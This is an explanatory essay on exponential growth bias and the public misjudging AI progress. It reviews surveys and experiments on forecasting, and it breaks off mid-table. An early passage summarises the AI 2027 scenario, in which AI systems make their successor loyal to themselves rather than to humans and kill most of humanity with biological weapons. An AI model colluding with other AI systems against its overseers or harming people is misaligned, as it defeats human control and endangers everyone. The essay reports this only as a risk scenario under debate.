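# Why people misjudge where technology trends lead, and what this means for public responses to AI risk

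## The claim that most people cannot see where technology is going

Technology forecasting means estimating what machines will be able to do in the future and how society will change as a result. The simplest method is extrapolation, which means assuming that a past pattern will continue. Governments and investors forecast this way, and so does anyone who puts off buying a laptop because they expect next year's to be faster for the same price.

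Many technologists believe that most people are bad at seeing where technology is going. The complaint is older than the current AI boom. The physicist Albert Bartlett spent decades warning that humanity's greatest flaw is its inability to understand exponential growth. *The AI Bottle* (Toback, 2026) retells his best-known illustration, in which bacteria in a bottle double in number every minute and fill it at noon. Five minutes earlier, the bottle is still about 97 per cent empty. In 2025 and 2026, several people in and around the AI industry made the same complaint about AI, and often concluded that the public will ignore the warnings because it cannot see where the technology is heading.

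### What the warnings say

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides the outlook behind the warnings into three expectations. The first is that within a few years AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems, which will speed up progress further. The second is that this feedback will quickly produce superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than the ablest humans at virtually every mental task. The third is that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives, whereas electricity took decades to do so. The fear is that people will lose control of such systems. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors published in April 2025, AI systems make their own successor loyal to themselves. In the ending, as summarised in *Yes, you should panic about AI* (Bregman, 2026), AI systems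 kill most of humanity with biological weapons in 2030. Writers on the subject call the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, existential risk. Many warnings about AI are milder and concern jobs.

### Who makes the claim, and how

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published a short essay called *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. The debate about AI reminded Schrittwieser of the first weeks of Covid-19, when politicians, journalists and most commentators kept treating the pandemic as remote or local, although anyone could have predicted its scale from the case counts. Schrittwieser argued that people misjudge AI in a similar way. Some notice that a system can write programs but makes mistakes, and conclude that it will never do the job as well as a person, forgetting that a few years earlier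 such a system was science fiction. Others chat with two successive models, notice little difference and decide that progress has stopped. As evidence against these conclusions, Schrittwieser cited measurements of models' time horizons by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Extrapolating the trend, Schrittwieser expected models to work alone for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026.

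Matt Shumer, co-founder of the AI company OthersideAI, brought the same comparison to a far larger audience. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) asked readers to recall February 2020, when someone stockpiling toilet paper seemed to have spent too long in a strange corner of the internet. Shumer thought AI was now in its own "this seems overblown" phase. The headline in *Fortune* added the prediction that most people "will be blindsided".

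Samuel Hammond, chief economist at a US think tank, contrasts two camps in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026). In the plain sense of those words, an empiricist goes by what has already happened and an extrapolator carries the trend forward. Hammond compares the months after ChatGPT's launch in 2022 to a beach where the sea has suddenly drawn back before a tsunami while most bathers carry on as before, and attributes "exponential blindness" to people who keep underestimating the pace of AI. Yet by Hammond's own account, most of the bathers had left the beach by February 2026. Fewer people needed convincing that AI was important, and the dispute had moved on to how large its effects would be and when they would come. Hammond's example of exponential blindness also fits poorly with a claim about the general public, because it concerns researchers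 at the University of Pennsylvania. They had argued that METR's curve was about to level off, and the same day two companies released models that kept to the trend. The researchers understood exponential growth but doubted that METR's curve would continue to follow it.

The fullest account of the psychology is a much older paper, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was already writing about the dangers of AI, reviewed several decades of experiments on human error and considered what they meant for threats to the whole species. The passage closest to the present claim is about floods. People on flood plains treated the worst flood in recent memory as the worst that could come. When dams stopped the frequent small floods, people took fewer precautions, and average yearly damage went up. Yudkowsky concluded that most people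 "do not extrapolate from experienced small hazards to a possibility of large risks", and that extinction is especially easy to underrate because nobody has lived through it.

That last step is an inference, since Yudkowsky noted that there was not yet any experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk. The chapter closes with a caution that people who quote such research tend to leave out. Yudkowsky warned that every true idea that makes someone uncomfortable will resemble some known psychological error, so anyone who accuses an opponent of bias should first refute the opponent's factual mistakes. Yudkowsky also admitted to having forecast a 90 per cent chance that AI would be developed between 2005 and 2025, with the peak in 2018. By 2008, Yudkowsky thought this forecast looked like "complete gibberish".

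### Lines, exponentials and S-curves

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the quantity doubles at a regular interval called the doubling time. Kucharski's *Exponentially counterintuitive* gives the rule of thumb that something growing at x per cent a week takes roughly 72/x weeks to double, so 6 per cent a week means doubling in about twelve weeks. Ten doublings make a quantity about a thousand times larger. An S-curve looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a limit. Total cases in an epidemic follow an S-curve because the virus runs out of people to infect.

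In the table below, the linear and exponential columns follow an example in the journal Inference. The S-curve starts out doubling at the same pace as the exponential column but has a limit of 1,000.

| Step | Linear (add 10) | Exponential (double) | S-curve (limit 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 21 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 41 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 61 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 81 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 101 | 1,024 | 506 |
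| 14 | 141 | 16,384 | 943 |

At step 4 the linear quantity is well ahead. At step 6 the three are almost level, and someone who knew only the current value could not tell them apart. Knowing the whole history up to step 4 would let them rule out the straight line, but not choose between the other two columns.

METR's time horizon has grown exponentially so far. Williams gives its doubling time as roughly seven months since 2019 and three to four months since 2024. Two doublings a year would multiply a quantity by about a million in a decade. The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* uses this calculation to argue that AI's modest present abilities are no reason for calm, but it concedes that the case for continued exponential growth is weaker for AI than it was for Covid.

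### Why a bias needs a right answer

In psychology, a bias is a systematic error: people miss a known right answer in the same direction. In one study that Yudkowsky describes, people judged that accidents cause as many deaths as disease, when disease causes about sixteen times as many. That judgment can be checked against death records, and estimates of compound interest can be checked just as clearly by calculation. At 7 per cent a year, $1,000 becomes $1,967 after ten years. A person who adds only $70 each year will answer $1,700, which is $267 too low.

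Forecasters have no data from 2035 showing whether AI growth will continue or level off, so they have to judge from what is driving it. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that every exponential eventually flattens but argues that it is hard to predict when. For an epidemic, forecasters can work this out from how fast the disease spreads, how readily patients recover and how many people it can still infect. AI forecasters know what data centres cost, but not why larger models keep getting better or whether that might stop. When the cause of a trend is unknown, Alexander falls back on the rule that it will continue, on average, for about as long as it has already lasted, which gives AI another seven years or so.

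A critic in the 2026 forum discussion *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* thinks this rule is worthless. A driver who has covered 100 metres and has a wall 10 metres ahead should not expect to cover another 100. The critic also extends the trend in Anthropic's annualised revenue, which grew 300-fold in three years to $30 billion in 2026. Growth at the same rate for another six years would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion in 2032, about 24 times current world economic output. Extending a trend can give the wrong answer, so people who decline to do so are not necessarily biased.

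Forecasters also have to account for things nobody has invented yet. *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström 2026) quotes the essayist Nassim Taleb, who imagines a Stone Age planner trying to foresee the wheel and argues that anyone who can describe it well enough to predict it is already on the way to building one. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi makes a similar point about AI. She calls it baseless to claim that a machine will probably build a smarter-than-human machine by 2030, because nobody can say what operations it would have to carry out to do so. Häggström replies that this kind of argument would rule out too many predictions. That seems right, since people have often foreseen roughly what a machine would do before anyone knew how to make it.

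An experimenter also cannot rely on experts for the correct answer. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), technologists and economists remain far apart on AI's effects even when they have an incentive to find common ground. Later events will settle some of these disputes, but a single outcome is weak evidence about a forecast, since an event with a 10 per cent chance sometimes happens.

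### From bad extrapolation to ignored warnings

Predicting that the public will dismiss warnings about AI requires several premises beyond the psychological claim that people extrapolate badly.

For this claim to hold for AI, people would have to be underestimating its growth. Laboratory studies mostly find that people underestimate exponential growth, but people do not get their ideas of AI from growth curves alone. Yudkowsky complained of news stories that cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries, and someone who underestimates exponential growth may still easily imagine a robot uprising.

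People would also have to form their opinions by extrapolating for themselves. On most technical questions, they instead take the word of a doctor, a newspaper or a relative, so whether they believe a warning depends on whom they trust.

People's concern about AI would have to depend on the forecast. But someone can worry about AI because of a child's homework or because they dislike the companies that sell it, and neither worry depends on how fast AI is improving.

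Finally, the error would have to last until it was too late to respond, and the Covid comparison counts against this. By Shumer's account, the whole world changed in about three weeks. People who had misread the curve in February were staying at home by the end of March. A defender of the claim can reply that a virus gives visible notice by filling hospitals, while a system beyond human control might give none. That is a serious reply, but it rests on the nature of AI rather than on how people misjudge trends. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, criticises the comparison for a different reason, which is that AI, unlike a virus, has to pass through markets, regulation, procurement and organisational inertia.

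Dismissing warnings about AI is poor evidence of bad extrapolation. The following critics may be wrong, but they have all noticed AI's rapid progress. Chilson and Frazier (2026), replying to Shumer in *Something big is happening in AI*, accept that AI can now complete long and complex tasks at record speed, but call the rest of Shumer's essay irresponsible. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, groups AI with transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet, and rejects the view that it is a potentially superintelligent entity. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, discounts the warnings because of earlier ones, such as the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's 1979 warning that the world was moving inescapably towards nuclear war.

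Some evidence also counts against the prediction. Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* puts the reported views of Shumer's essay at more than 80 million, and by autumn 2026 most Americans polled said that AI worried them. But people who viewed the essay may not have believed it, and those who worry may not have acted.

### Six steps from trend to response

The claim that people cannot see where technology is going conflates several abilities. To get from a trend to a sensible response without help, a person has to do six things, and can go wrong at each.

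1. Judge the present state of the technology. Someone who tried a free chatbot two years ago may take its mistakes for the limits of today's best systems.
2. Project the growth. Having seen a quantity go from 2 to 4, a person expects 6 next, when the pattern is doubling and the next value is 8.
3. Model the processes involved. A forecaster might treat the speed of AI research as fixed although AI now does part of the research, or forget that chips and electricity can run short.
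4. Derive the social effects. It is easy to assume that a machine able to draft contracts will leave law firms as they are, and just as easy to assume that it will empty them within a year.
5. Accept the result. A person who dislikes the conclusion may go back over the reasoning looking for a flaw, having never checked a pleasant conclusion half so hard.
6. Act. People can believe a warning and still sit tight because nobody else is moving. In an experiment that Yudkowsky recounts, 75 per cent of people alone in a room left to report smoke coming in under the door, but when three people sat there together, someone reported it only 38 per cent of the time.

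Small errors compound along such a chain. If a person had a 90 per cent chance of getting each step right, and the steps were independent, the chance of getting all six right would be 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 per cent. The same calculation applies to the technologist issuing the warning, whose forecast also depends on getting the first four steps right. Errors can also cancel, as when someone underrates today's systems and overrates their rate of improvement. And a person who trusts a good adviser can skip the first four steps.

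## Judging what AI can already do

A forecast that starts from the wrong figure will be wrong even if it gets the growth rate right. Suppose AI's time horizon doubles every four months, which is close to its recent pace. Someone who still has last year's systems in mind starts from an eighth of the true figure. If they get the growth rate right, their forecast stays at an eighth of the true figure, and they expect every milestone a year late. Someone who starts from the right figure but thinks the doubling time is eight months does better at first, but two years ahead their forecast is also an eighth of the true figure.

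### Twelve tasks in 2017

Meikle (2018), in *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a doctoral dissertation in business administration at the University of Utah, argued that people misjudge AI for two reasons. Exponential growth bias, the tendency to see exponential growth as closer to a straight line than it is, makes them underestimate how fast AI improves. Motivated reasoning, the tendency to weigh evidence in favour of the conclusion one wants to be true, makes them reject results they dislike. Meikle ran six studies with between 213 and 909 participants each. The participants, all in the United States, came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, and earned between 10 and 30 cents. Study 1 measured participants' beliefs about what AI could already do. The later studies compared lay and expert forecasts, tested estimates of exponential growth, and measured how readily people accept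 unwelcome conclusions.

In Study 1, on 19 September 2017, Meikle asked 213 people what year they thought "computers/robots" would be able to do each of 12 tasks, or had already done it. Participants also gave a range of years that they were 90 per cent sure contained the right answer. They could write "never" if they thought no machine would ever manage the task.

| Task | Status in 2017, according to Meikle | Median answer | "Never" |
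|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human at matching images | Done in 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | Done in 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional poker player | Done in 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | Done in 2017 | 2020 | 5% |
| Produce music that passes as human | Arguable | 2030 | 30% |
| Translate as well as a human | Arguable | 2025 | 15% |
| Write programs comparable to human ones | Arguable | 2030 | 15% |
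| Write news articles that pass as human | Arguable | 2030 | 29% |
| Host a game show | Not done | 2030 | 26% |
| Organise a fundraiser | Not done | 2050 | 41% |
| Write a blockbuster screenplay | Not done | Never | 52% |
| Found a religion | Not done | Never | 73% |

For each of the four tasks that AI had already done, more than half of the participants thought AI would first do it in the future. Poker is the clearest case. A program called Libratus had beaten four professionals over a 20-day tournament earlier that year, yet the median participant expected a machine to beat one professional in 2020.

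The "done" label for cancer is the weakest, although the result looks the most striking, with a median answer 14 years after Meikle's date. Meikle's main evidence was a 2016 television interview about IBM's Watson system. A cancer centre in North Carolina had given Watson the records of 1,000 patients. Watson suggested the same treatments as the doctors in 99 per cent of cases, and in 30 per cent it also found one that they had missed. But choosing a treatment for someone already known to have cancer is a different task from identifying the cancer. The interview, as Meikle quotes it, also doesn't establish that the extra treatments would have helped anyone. Meikle had better evidence that machines could diagnose an eye disease, since Google researchers had a system that detected diabetic retinopathy as well as trained specialists did. Participants who doubted in 2017 that computers could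 identify types of cancer may therefore have been right.

Excluding the cancer task, the median answers are three to five years late, and at most 10 per cent of participants said "never". Even that gap is hard to interpret. All 12 medians fall after 2017, and all those that are dates are round numbers. A person who knew nothing about AI and always guessed "a few years from now" would seem to underestimate AI on the tasks it had already done and to be right about those it hadn't. The 90 per cent ranges could have shown how unsure people were, but Meikle reported only the medians and the share who answered "never".

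Meikle attributed the late answers to exponential growth bias. Study 1 cannot test that explanation, because knowing about a poker tournament doesn't require extrapolation. A person who missed the news will have an outdated picture of AI, however well they understand exponential growth.

### What people conclude from a silly mistake

Most people learn about AI by trying it or hearing about someone else's experience with it. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose that people interpret these experiences through "human projection", judging an AI as they would judge a person.

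Their model has two parts. The first describes how people judge one another. An observer assumes that someone has a single level of ability, and that the chance of success rises with ability and falls with the difficulty of the task. A failure on an easy task is then stronger evidence of low ability than a failure on a hard one, and a success on a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than a success on an easy one. The second part carries this over to AI:

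perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

Here λ ranges from 0, for someone who ignores how hard tasks are for people, to 1, for someone who assumes that exactly the same tasks are hard for AI.

An invented example shows how much a single mistake can lower an observer's expectations. Suppose a solver is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong solver gets 98 per cent of easy problems and 50 per cent of hard ones right, and a weak solver gets 80 and 10 per cent. Before seeing any results, an observer should expect success on a hard problem 30 per cent of the time. If the solver fails a hard problem, the chance that it is strong drops from 50 to 36 per cent, and expected success on the next hard problem drops to 24 per cent. If it instead fails an easy problem, the chance that it is strong drops to 9 per cent, and expected success on a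 hard problem drops to 14 per cent. This reasoning is sound for a human solver, but it misleads when the solver is a machine whose mistakes on easy problems have little to do with its performance on hard ones.

Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to adults online and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. They measured a problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82 per cent correctly, against 67 per cent for the average person. But it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so knowing how hard people found a problem was almost no help in predicting whether ChatGPT would solve it.

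The researchers then paid 911 people for accurate predictions of whether ChatGPT would answer problems correctly. On average, participants gave it an 80 per cent chance, which was almost exactly right. But they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones, putting its chances at about 90 per cent on the easiest and 65 per cent on the hardest.

In the next stage, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw how it had done on a different one, and then estimated again. Their estimates fell further if ChatGPT had failed an easy problem than if it had failed a hard one, by roughly 5 percentage points in the regression results. Difficulty mattered more when ChatGPT succeeded, as solving a hard problem raised estimates by about 13 points more than solving an easy one. People may therefore underestimate AI if they see only chatbots' mistakes, or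 trust it with simple jobs that it gets wrong if they see only its successes.

The same habit led people to use AI for everything or for nothing. In another experiment, 117 participants assigned problems either to people or to an AI that was right 66 per cent of the time. People were right on 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, so the best plan was to use the AI only for the hard ones. After 60 rounds of practice, 34 per cent of those who had met the AI as a humanlike assistant named Morgan gave it both kinds of problem, compared with 15 per cent of those to whom it had been described as a black box. In the Morgan group, 55 per cent chose the best plan, compared with 73 per cent in the black box group. In an earlier sample of 309 people, those given the black box description were also less likely to use the AI for everything, but they were no more likely to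 choose the best plan.

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested projection outside mathematics, with a chatbot called Dewey that answers questions on a parenting website. Dewey picks from answers that people have checked in advance, so when it makes a mistake, it typically gives a good answer to the wrong question. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges, three with useful answers and two with useless ones. Half of the participants saw useless answers that reflected a misunderstanding a person might have, such as advice on where to install a car seat when someone had asked which brand to buy. The other half saw answers that were just as useless but stranger, such as recommending baby food brands in reply to the same question.

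The strange answers lowered people's estimates of how often Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly by 80 per cent more than the understandable ones did. Of the people who had seen strange answers, 39 per cent chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 per cent of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3 per cent of those who had seen strange answers used Dewey, compared with 3.3 per cent of the others. The choice of link is the more reliable result, because those usage figures represent only about 6 and 15 people.

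ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and later systems' mistakes may not be spread as evenly. If AI came to fail mainly where people fail, projection would give the right answer. Dreyfuss and Raux declined to call projection a bias, since a user who knows little about how a system works may have nothing better to go on than human performance. However, other research also suggests that people misjudge what AI can do. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites earlier findings that people underestimate a system if they encounter its weaknesses first, and that they tend to decide that a language model either can or cannot do something, with nothing in between.

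### Which AI people have seen

By 2026 nearly every American had heard of AI, but many had little experience of it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults that February, found that about half of adults, and about three quarters of those aged 65 and over, never used chatbots. About seven in ten non-users said they were unlikely to try one in the next 12 months. Six in ten adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, so many non-users have probably encountered AI that way. But people who know AI only from those summaries have never seen it carry out a long piece of work.

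People who use chatbots can also misjudge what AI can do. In an Ipsos (2026) survey of 1,032 AI users for the research organisation Epoch AI, 62 per cent said they had used AI for only one or two quick tasks on their heaviest day of the previous week, and just 6 per cent had relied on it heavily. Among those who used AI for work, a third had a service that their employer paid for or provided. YouGov (2026) found that 41 per cent of daily users could say what "LLM" stands for (large language model), compared with 34 per cent of all Americans. Knowing the abbreviation is a poor test of understanding what AI can do, but the small difference suggests that people can use AI every day without learning much about it.

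People's judgments also depend on which version of an AI they use. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than OpenAI's best, although people might expect an AI they can talk to to be the smartest. When asked in April 2026 when its knowledge ended, it gave a date two years earlier. Willison was responding to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had contrasted the free voice mode, which fumbled very simple questions, with OpenAI's most expensive coding system, which could spend an hour restructuring a program. The median participant in Meikle's Study 1 had expected AI to write programs comparable to human ones in 2030. A user of the paid system had good reason to think this had come early, while a user of the free voice mode might have thought it was still far off.

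Karpathy also thought that experience with AI went out of date quickly. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* summarises a talk in which he said that people who had formed their view of AI from ChatGPT in 2025 needed to look again as of December, because systems that carry out long tasks had begun to work. This is an expert's impression, and neither Karpathy nor Willison measured what free and paying users believe. Still, an intelligent person might underestimate AI because they tried it once and have not tried it since, which is a simpler explanation than exponential growth bias.

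### Expecting too much

People also overestimate what AI can do for them. In a preregistered study, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 401 American adults to predict how long it would take to do 24 short tasks, such as naming an Olympic medallist or summarising an article. Another 836 did the tasks, either alone or with the AI model GPT-4o.

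The first group expected AI to save an average of 68 seconds per task, but people with AI took about as long as people without it. The group accurately predicted how long people would take alone, but underestimated the time with AI by almost a minute. AI did save 26 seconds on the harder tasks. On a logic problem, people expected it to save more than two minutes, but it added nearly two, largely because they had to make sense of long, difficult answers. People who used AI often were no better at predicting the time than people who rarely did.

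Yu and colleagues suspect that people confuse time with effort. Participants who had AI rated the work 0.6 points easier on a seven-point scale, though they finished no faster. All the tasks took less than five minutes, so AI could still save a lot of time on longer work. The study also measured time saved, which depends on how long people take to write requests and read answers as well as on what the AI can do. GPT-4o replied in only about three seconds, so a faster model would hardly have helped. People can therefore overestimate how much AI will help with a simple task, such as a shopping list, and still not know that it can write a working program.

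Skilled users can make the same mistake. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study in which AI made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower, although they had expected it to make them faster. Later systems have far surpassed the early-2025 tools used in that study, but the result shows why people's reports of time saved need checking against measured times. The same caution applies to the Anthropic survey in *The AI expectations gap*, where Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked people how much time AI saved on tasks that suited it. Among US adults who used AI at work, 26 per cent said that it cut the time to a quarter or less, compared with 59 per cent of Anthropic's staff. The staff may have known better how to use AI, had work that suited it better, or overestimated their savings more. The survey cannot separate these explanations because it relied on respondents' own estimates.

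## Projecting exponential growth

Even someone who knows exactly what AI can do today still has to project how its abilities will grow. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have tested how well people project exponential growth, mostly with questions about money, pollution and epidemics. People's answers are usually too low, and the size of the error depends heavily on the wording of the question.

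### Compound growth and how people misread it

An amount P that grows at a rate i per period reaches P × (1 + i)^t after t periods. At 9 per cent a year, one dollar grows to 1.09^10, or $2.37, after ten years. Someone who estimates the total by adding nine cents for each year gets $1.90.

The economists Levy and Tasoff (2012), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, put both readings into one formula. They imagine a person who treats a fraction α of the interest as earning further interest, and the rest as cash under a mattress:

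perceived value = P × [(1 + αi)^t + (1 − α) × i × t]

When α is 1, the second term disappears and the person reads the growth correctly. When α is 0, the first term is simply 1, which leaves the straight line P × (1 + it). A person with any value below 1 has exponential growth bias. For a dollar at 9 per cent, the formula gives these expectations:

| Reading of the growth | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
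|---|---|---|---|
| Fully biased (α = 0) | $1.90 | $2.80 | $4.60 |
| Partly biased (α = 0.53) | $2.02 | $3.39 | $8.14 |
| Correct (α = 1) | $2.37 | $5.60 | $31.41 |

After ten years at 9 per cent interest, even the fully biased person underestimates what a dollar will grow to by only 47 cents. After 40 years, they expect about a seventh of the true amount. Partial understanding helps less than one might hope. Someone with an α of 0.53 knows that interest compounds, but in the long run expects it to compound at about 4.8 per cent instead of 9.

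The formula also implies that people exaggerate declines. An asset that loses 10 per cent a year keeps 59 per cent of its value after five years, but a fully biased person expects it to keep only 50 per cent. If the price of a computing job halved every year, that person would expect it to be free after two years. So the bias is different from a general reluctance to believe in change.

### How common the bias is

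Levy and Tasoff asked a representative sample of Americans quiz-like financial questions and paid them for accuracy. Participants answered online and could use a calculator or ask a friend. Even so, about a third had an α of 0, meaning that they treated compound growth as linear. The median α was 0.53, and 96 per cent of participants were below 1, the value for someone who perceives compound growth correctly.

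The bias did not vary with age or education, which suggests that people do not grow out of it. After controlling for income, education and age, people who estimated growth correctly had 62 per cent more in life savings than people with an α of 0. This is a correlation, and some people may have learned about compound interest because they had savings to watch. But if experience with money corrected the bias, older people should have shown less of it than younger people, and they did not.

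People who know they are bad at projecting exponential growth can get help. In a separate laboratory experiment, Levy and Tasoff measured how much participants would pay for the correct answers. Errors cost participants $13.94 on average, so if they had known how badly they were doing, they should have been willing to pay up to about that much, but on average they would pay only $5.76. Levy and Tasoff calculated that participants expected to earn 74 per cent more than they actually did.

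### Guessing without a calculator

In Study 3, which used much steeper growth, Meikle asked 455 people to imagine depositing $1 in a bank at one of six yearly growth rates. Participants saw the balance at the end of each of the first three years, then guessed the balance after 20 and 40 years. The errors below are median distances from the right answer, whether the guess was too high or too low.

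| Yearly growth | $1 after 20 years | Median error at 20 years | Too low at 20 years | Too low at 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | $3.73 | 61.0% | 79.2% |
| 25% | $86.74 | $66 | 79.5% | 87.7% |
| 50% | $3,325 | $3,285 | 97.6% | 100% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | $1.03 million | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| 250% | $76.1 billion | $76.1 billion | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 500% | $3.66 quadrillion | $3.66 quadrillion | 98.6% | 94.5% |

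Nearly everyone in the 50 per cent group guessed too low, so a median error of $3,285 implies a typical guess of about $40. Linear growth would have given $11. The typical participant therefore expected faster than linear growth, but still guessed too low by a factor of about 80.

At 10 per cent the bias was much milder. Of the 77 people in the group, 61 per cent guessed too low at 20 years, which is not clearly different from an even split. Even at this rate, someone who ignores compounding would answer $3.00, less than half of the right answer. That error happens to equal the median error.

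Meikle had predicted that people would become less accurate as growth rates rose, and they did. Their error as a share of the right answer was 55 per cent at a growth rate of 10 per cent, 76 per cent at 25 per cent and 99 per cent at 50 per cent. The error in dollars also rose, but this was almost bound to happen, since the right answer goes from under $7 to several quadrillion dollars.

Participants could not use a calculator or scratch paper, because Meikle wanted their best guess. Few people can multiply 1.5 by itself 20 times in their heads, so someone who understands compounding might still guess $500. Participants also had little reason to try hard for their 20 cents. The results therefore describe only first impressions, and an official or investor with a spreadsheet might do far better.

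How much people's projections can improve depends on why they get them wrong. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) separate arithmetic problems from conceptual ones. A calculator solves arithmetic problems but doesn't help someone who does not realise that growth compounds or who enters the wrong sum. Participants in their experiment strongly overestimated their own accuracy, and the amount they would pay for help with the arithmetic was almost unrelated to how much it would have helped them. Levy and Tasoff's survey also suggests that arithmetic is not the only problem. A third of their sample answered as if growth were linear even though they were allowed to use a calculator, although some may not have bothered to use one.

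Even people who study the bias can miss a wrong figure. In 2024 Meikle and a co-author published a paper based on this research, which the University of Kansas announced in a press release, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*. In the release, Meikle asks whether one would rather have a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times, and says the doubled penny would be worth "more than 184 billion dollars". The correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much and well over a thousand times the world's yearly output. A penny reaches roughly $184 billion after only 44 doublings. The digits are right, so Meikle probably confused the names of large numbers, and "more than" keeps the statement technically true. But evidently nobody who read the text before its release noticed the problem.

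### The experiment of 1975

Most of this research goes back to an experiment that the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published in 1975. They asked people to extend exponential series, such as figures for pollution, shown in tables and graphs. In the result that later writers usually quote, 90 per cent of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two thirds gave less than a tenth of it (reported in Teichman and Zamir 2022).

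Wagenaar and Sagaria described the error with a formula in which people shrink the exponent. Levy and Tasoff replaced it for several reasons. Taken literally, the formula implies that people underestimate growth even after a single period, when no interest has yet compounded. It also cannot represent someone who projects growth as a straight line, as about a third of Levy and Tasoff's sample did.

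The 1975 experiment drew renewed attention during the Covid-19 pandemic, when scientists cited it as evidence that people could not understand how the virus spread. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, objected that the research had become famous despite its flaws. As the title suggests, the conclusion may be right even if the experiment did not properly support it.

Apart from Hamann's objections, asking people to continue a series has the weakness that they must first work out the rule behind the numbers, and more than one rule can fit. Someone who expects governments to curb pollution, for example, has a good reason to answer below the exponential value, so their low answer would not be a bias.

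Later experimenters avoided this problem by stating the rule. A participant who knows that a bank pays 50 per cent a year does not have to infer the rule and has no reason to expect the growth to slow. Meikle used this method, as did Levy and Tasoff. Levy and Tasoff's study is stronger because its sample was representative, and participants earned more for better answers and could calculate if they wished. Its results do not depend on the 1975 experiment.

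There is also some evidence that the difficulty is specific to exponential curves. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots. Participants extended straight-line trends precisely and with little bias, so they could read a graph well enough.

### Guessing the course of an epidemic

In March 2020, known coronavirus infections in the United States rose from a few dozen to 200,000. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans in the second half of that month.

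In the first experiment, participants guessed the total number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so the growth they described was close to a straight line. On average they underestimated the outbreak's growth by 45.7 per cent. Conservatives' guesses implied slower growth than liberals' did, which Lammers and colleagues connect with President Trump's remarks playing down the virus. This experiment tested what people believed about the recent past, and they could have got those beliefs from the news or a politician without projecting anything.

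In the second experiment, half of the participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase, and that cases in the United States were doubling every three days. Those who read it gave estimates with a more realistic curve and were more supportive of social distancing. However, they may have supported distancing because they had just learned how fast the disease was spreading, rather than because they better understood exponential growth.

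Lammers and colleagues closed that gap in the third experiment by giving everyone the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then asking for the number 15 days later. Half the participants answered straight away, and the other half first estimated the number at four intermediate points, three days apart. Each step was one doubling, so the second group only had to double the number five times, which multiplies it by 32. Their final estimates were 173 per cent higher than the first group's. The second group also supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly, and a statistical analysis linked this support to their higher estimates.

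This is the best evidence that correcting the bias can change what people want done, because both groups had the same facts. But the researchers asked for opinions immediately after the exercise and did not check whether anyone later stayed at home. The news was also full of hospitals running out of room, so participants already had a vivid idea of what a large number of cases would mean. Earlier attempts to teach people to avoid the bias had often failed, and Lammers and colleagues suggest that people were readier to learn this time because the threat was personal and heavily covered.

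### Which presentations help

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, described the same outbreak in different ways to 459 students at Swiss universities, none of whom studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. An imaginary country had 974 cases, a number that would grow to about a million in 30 days. Some students read that cases grew by 26 per cent a day, and others read that they doubled every three days, which is the same rate. Some had to estimate the number of cases after 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a million. As in Meikle's study, the researchers asked for intuitive answers without a calculator.

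| Description of growth | Question | Right answer | Median answer | Underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
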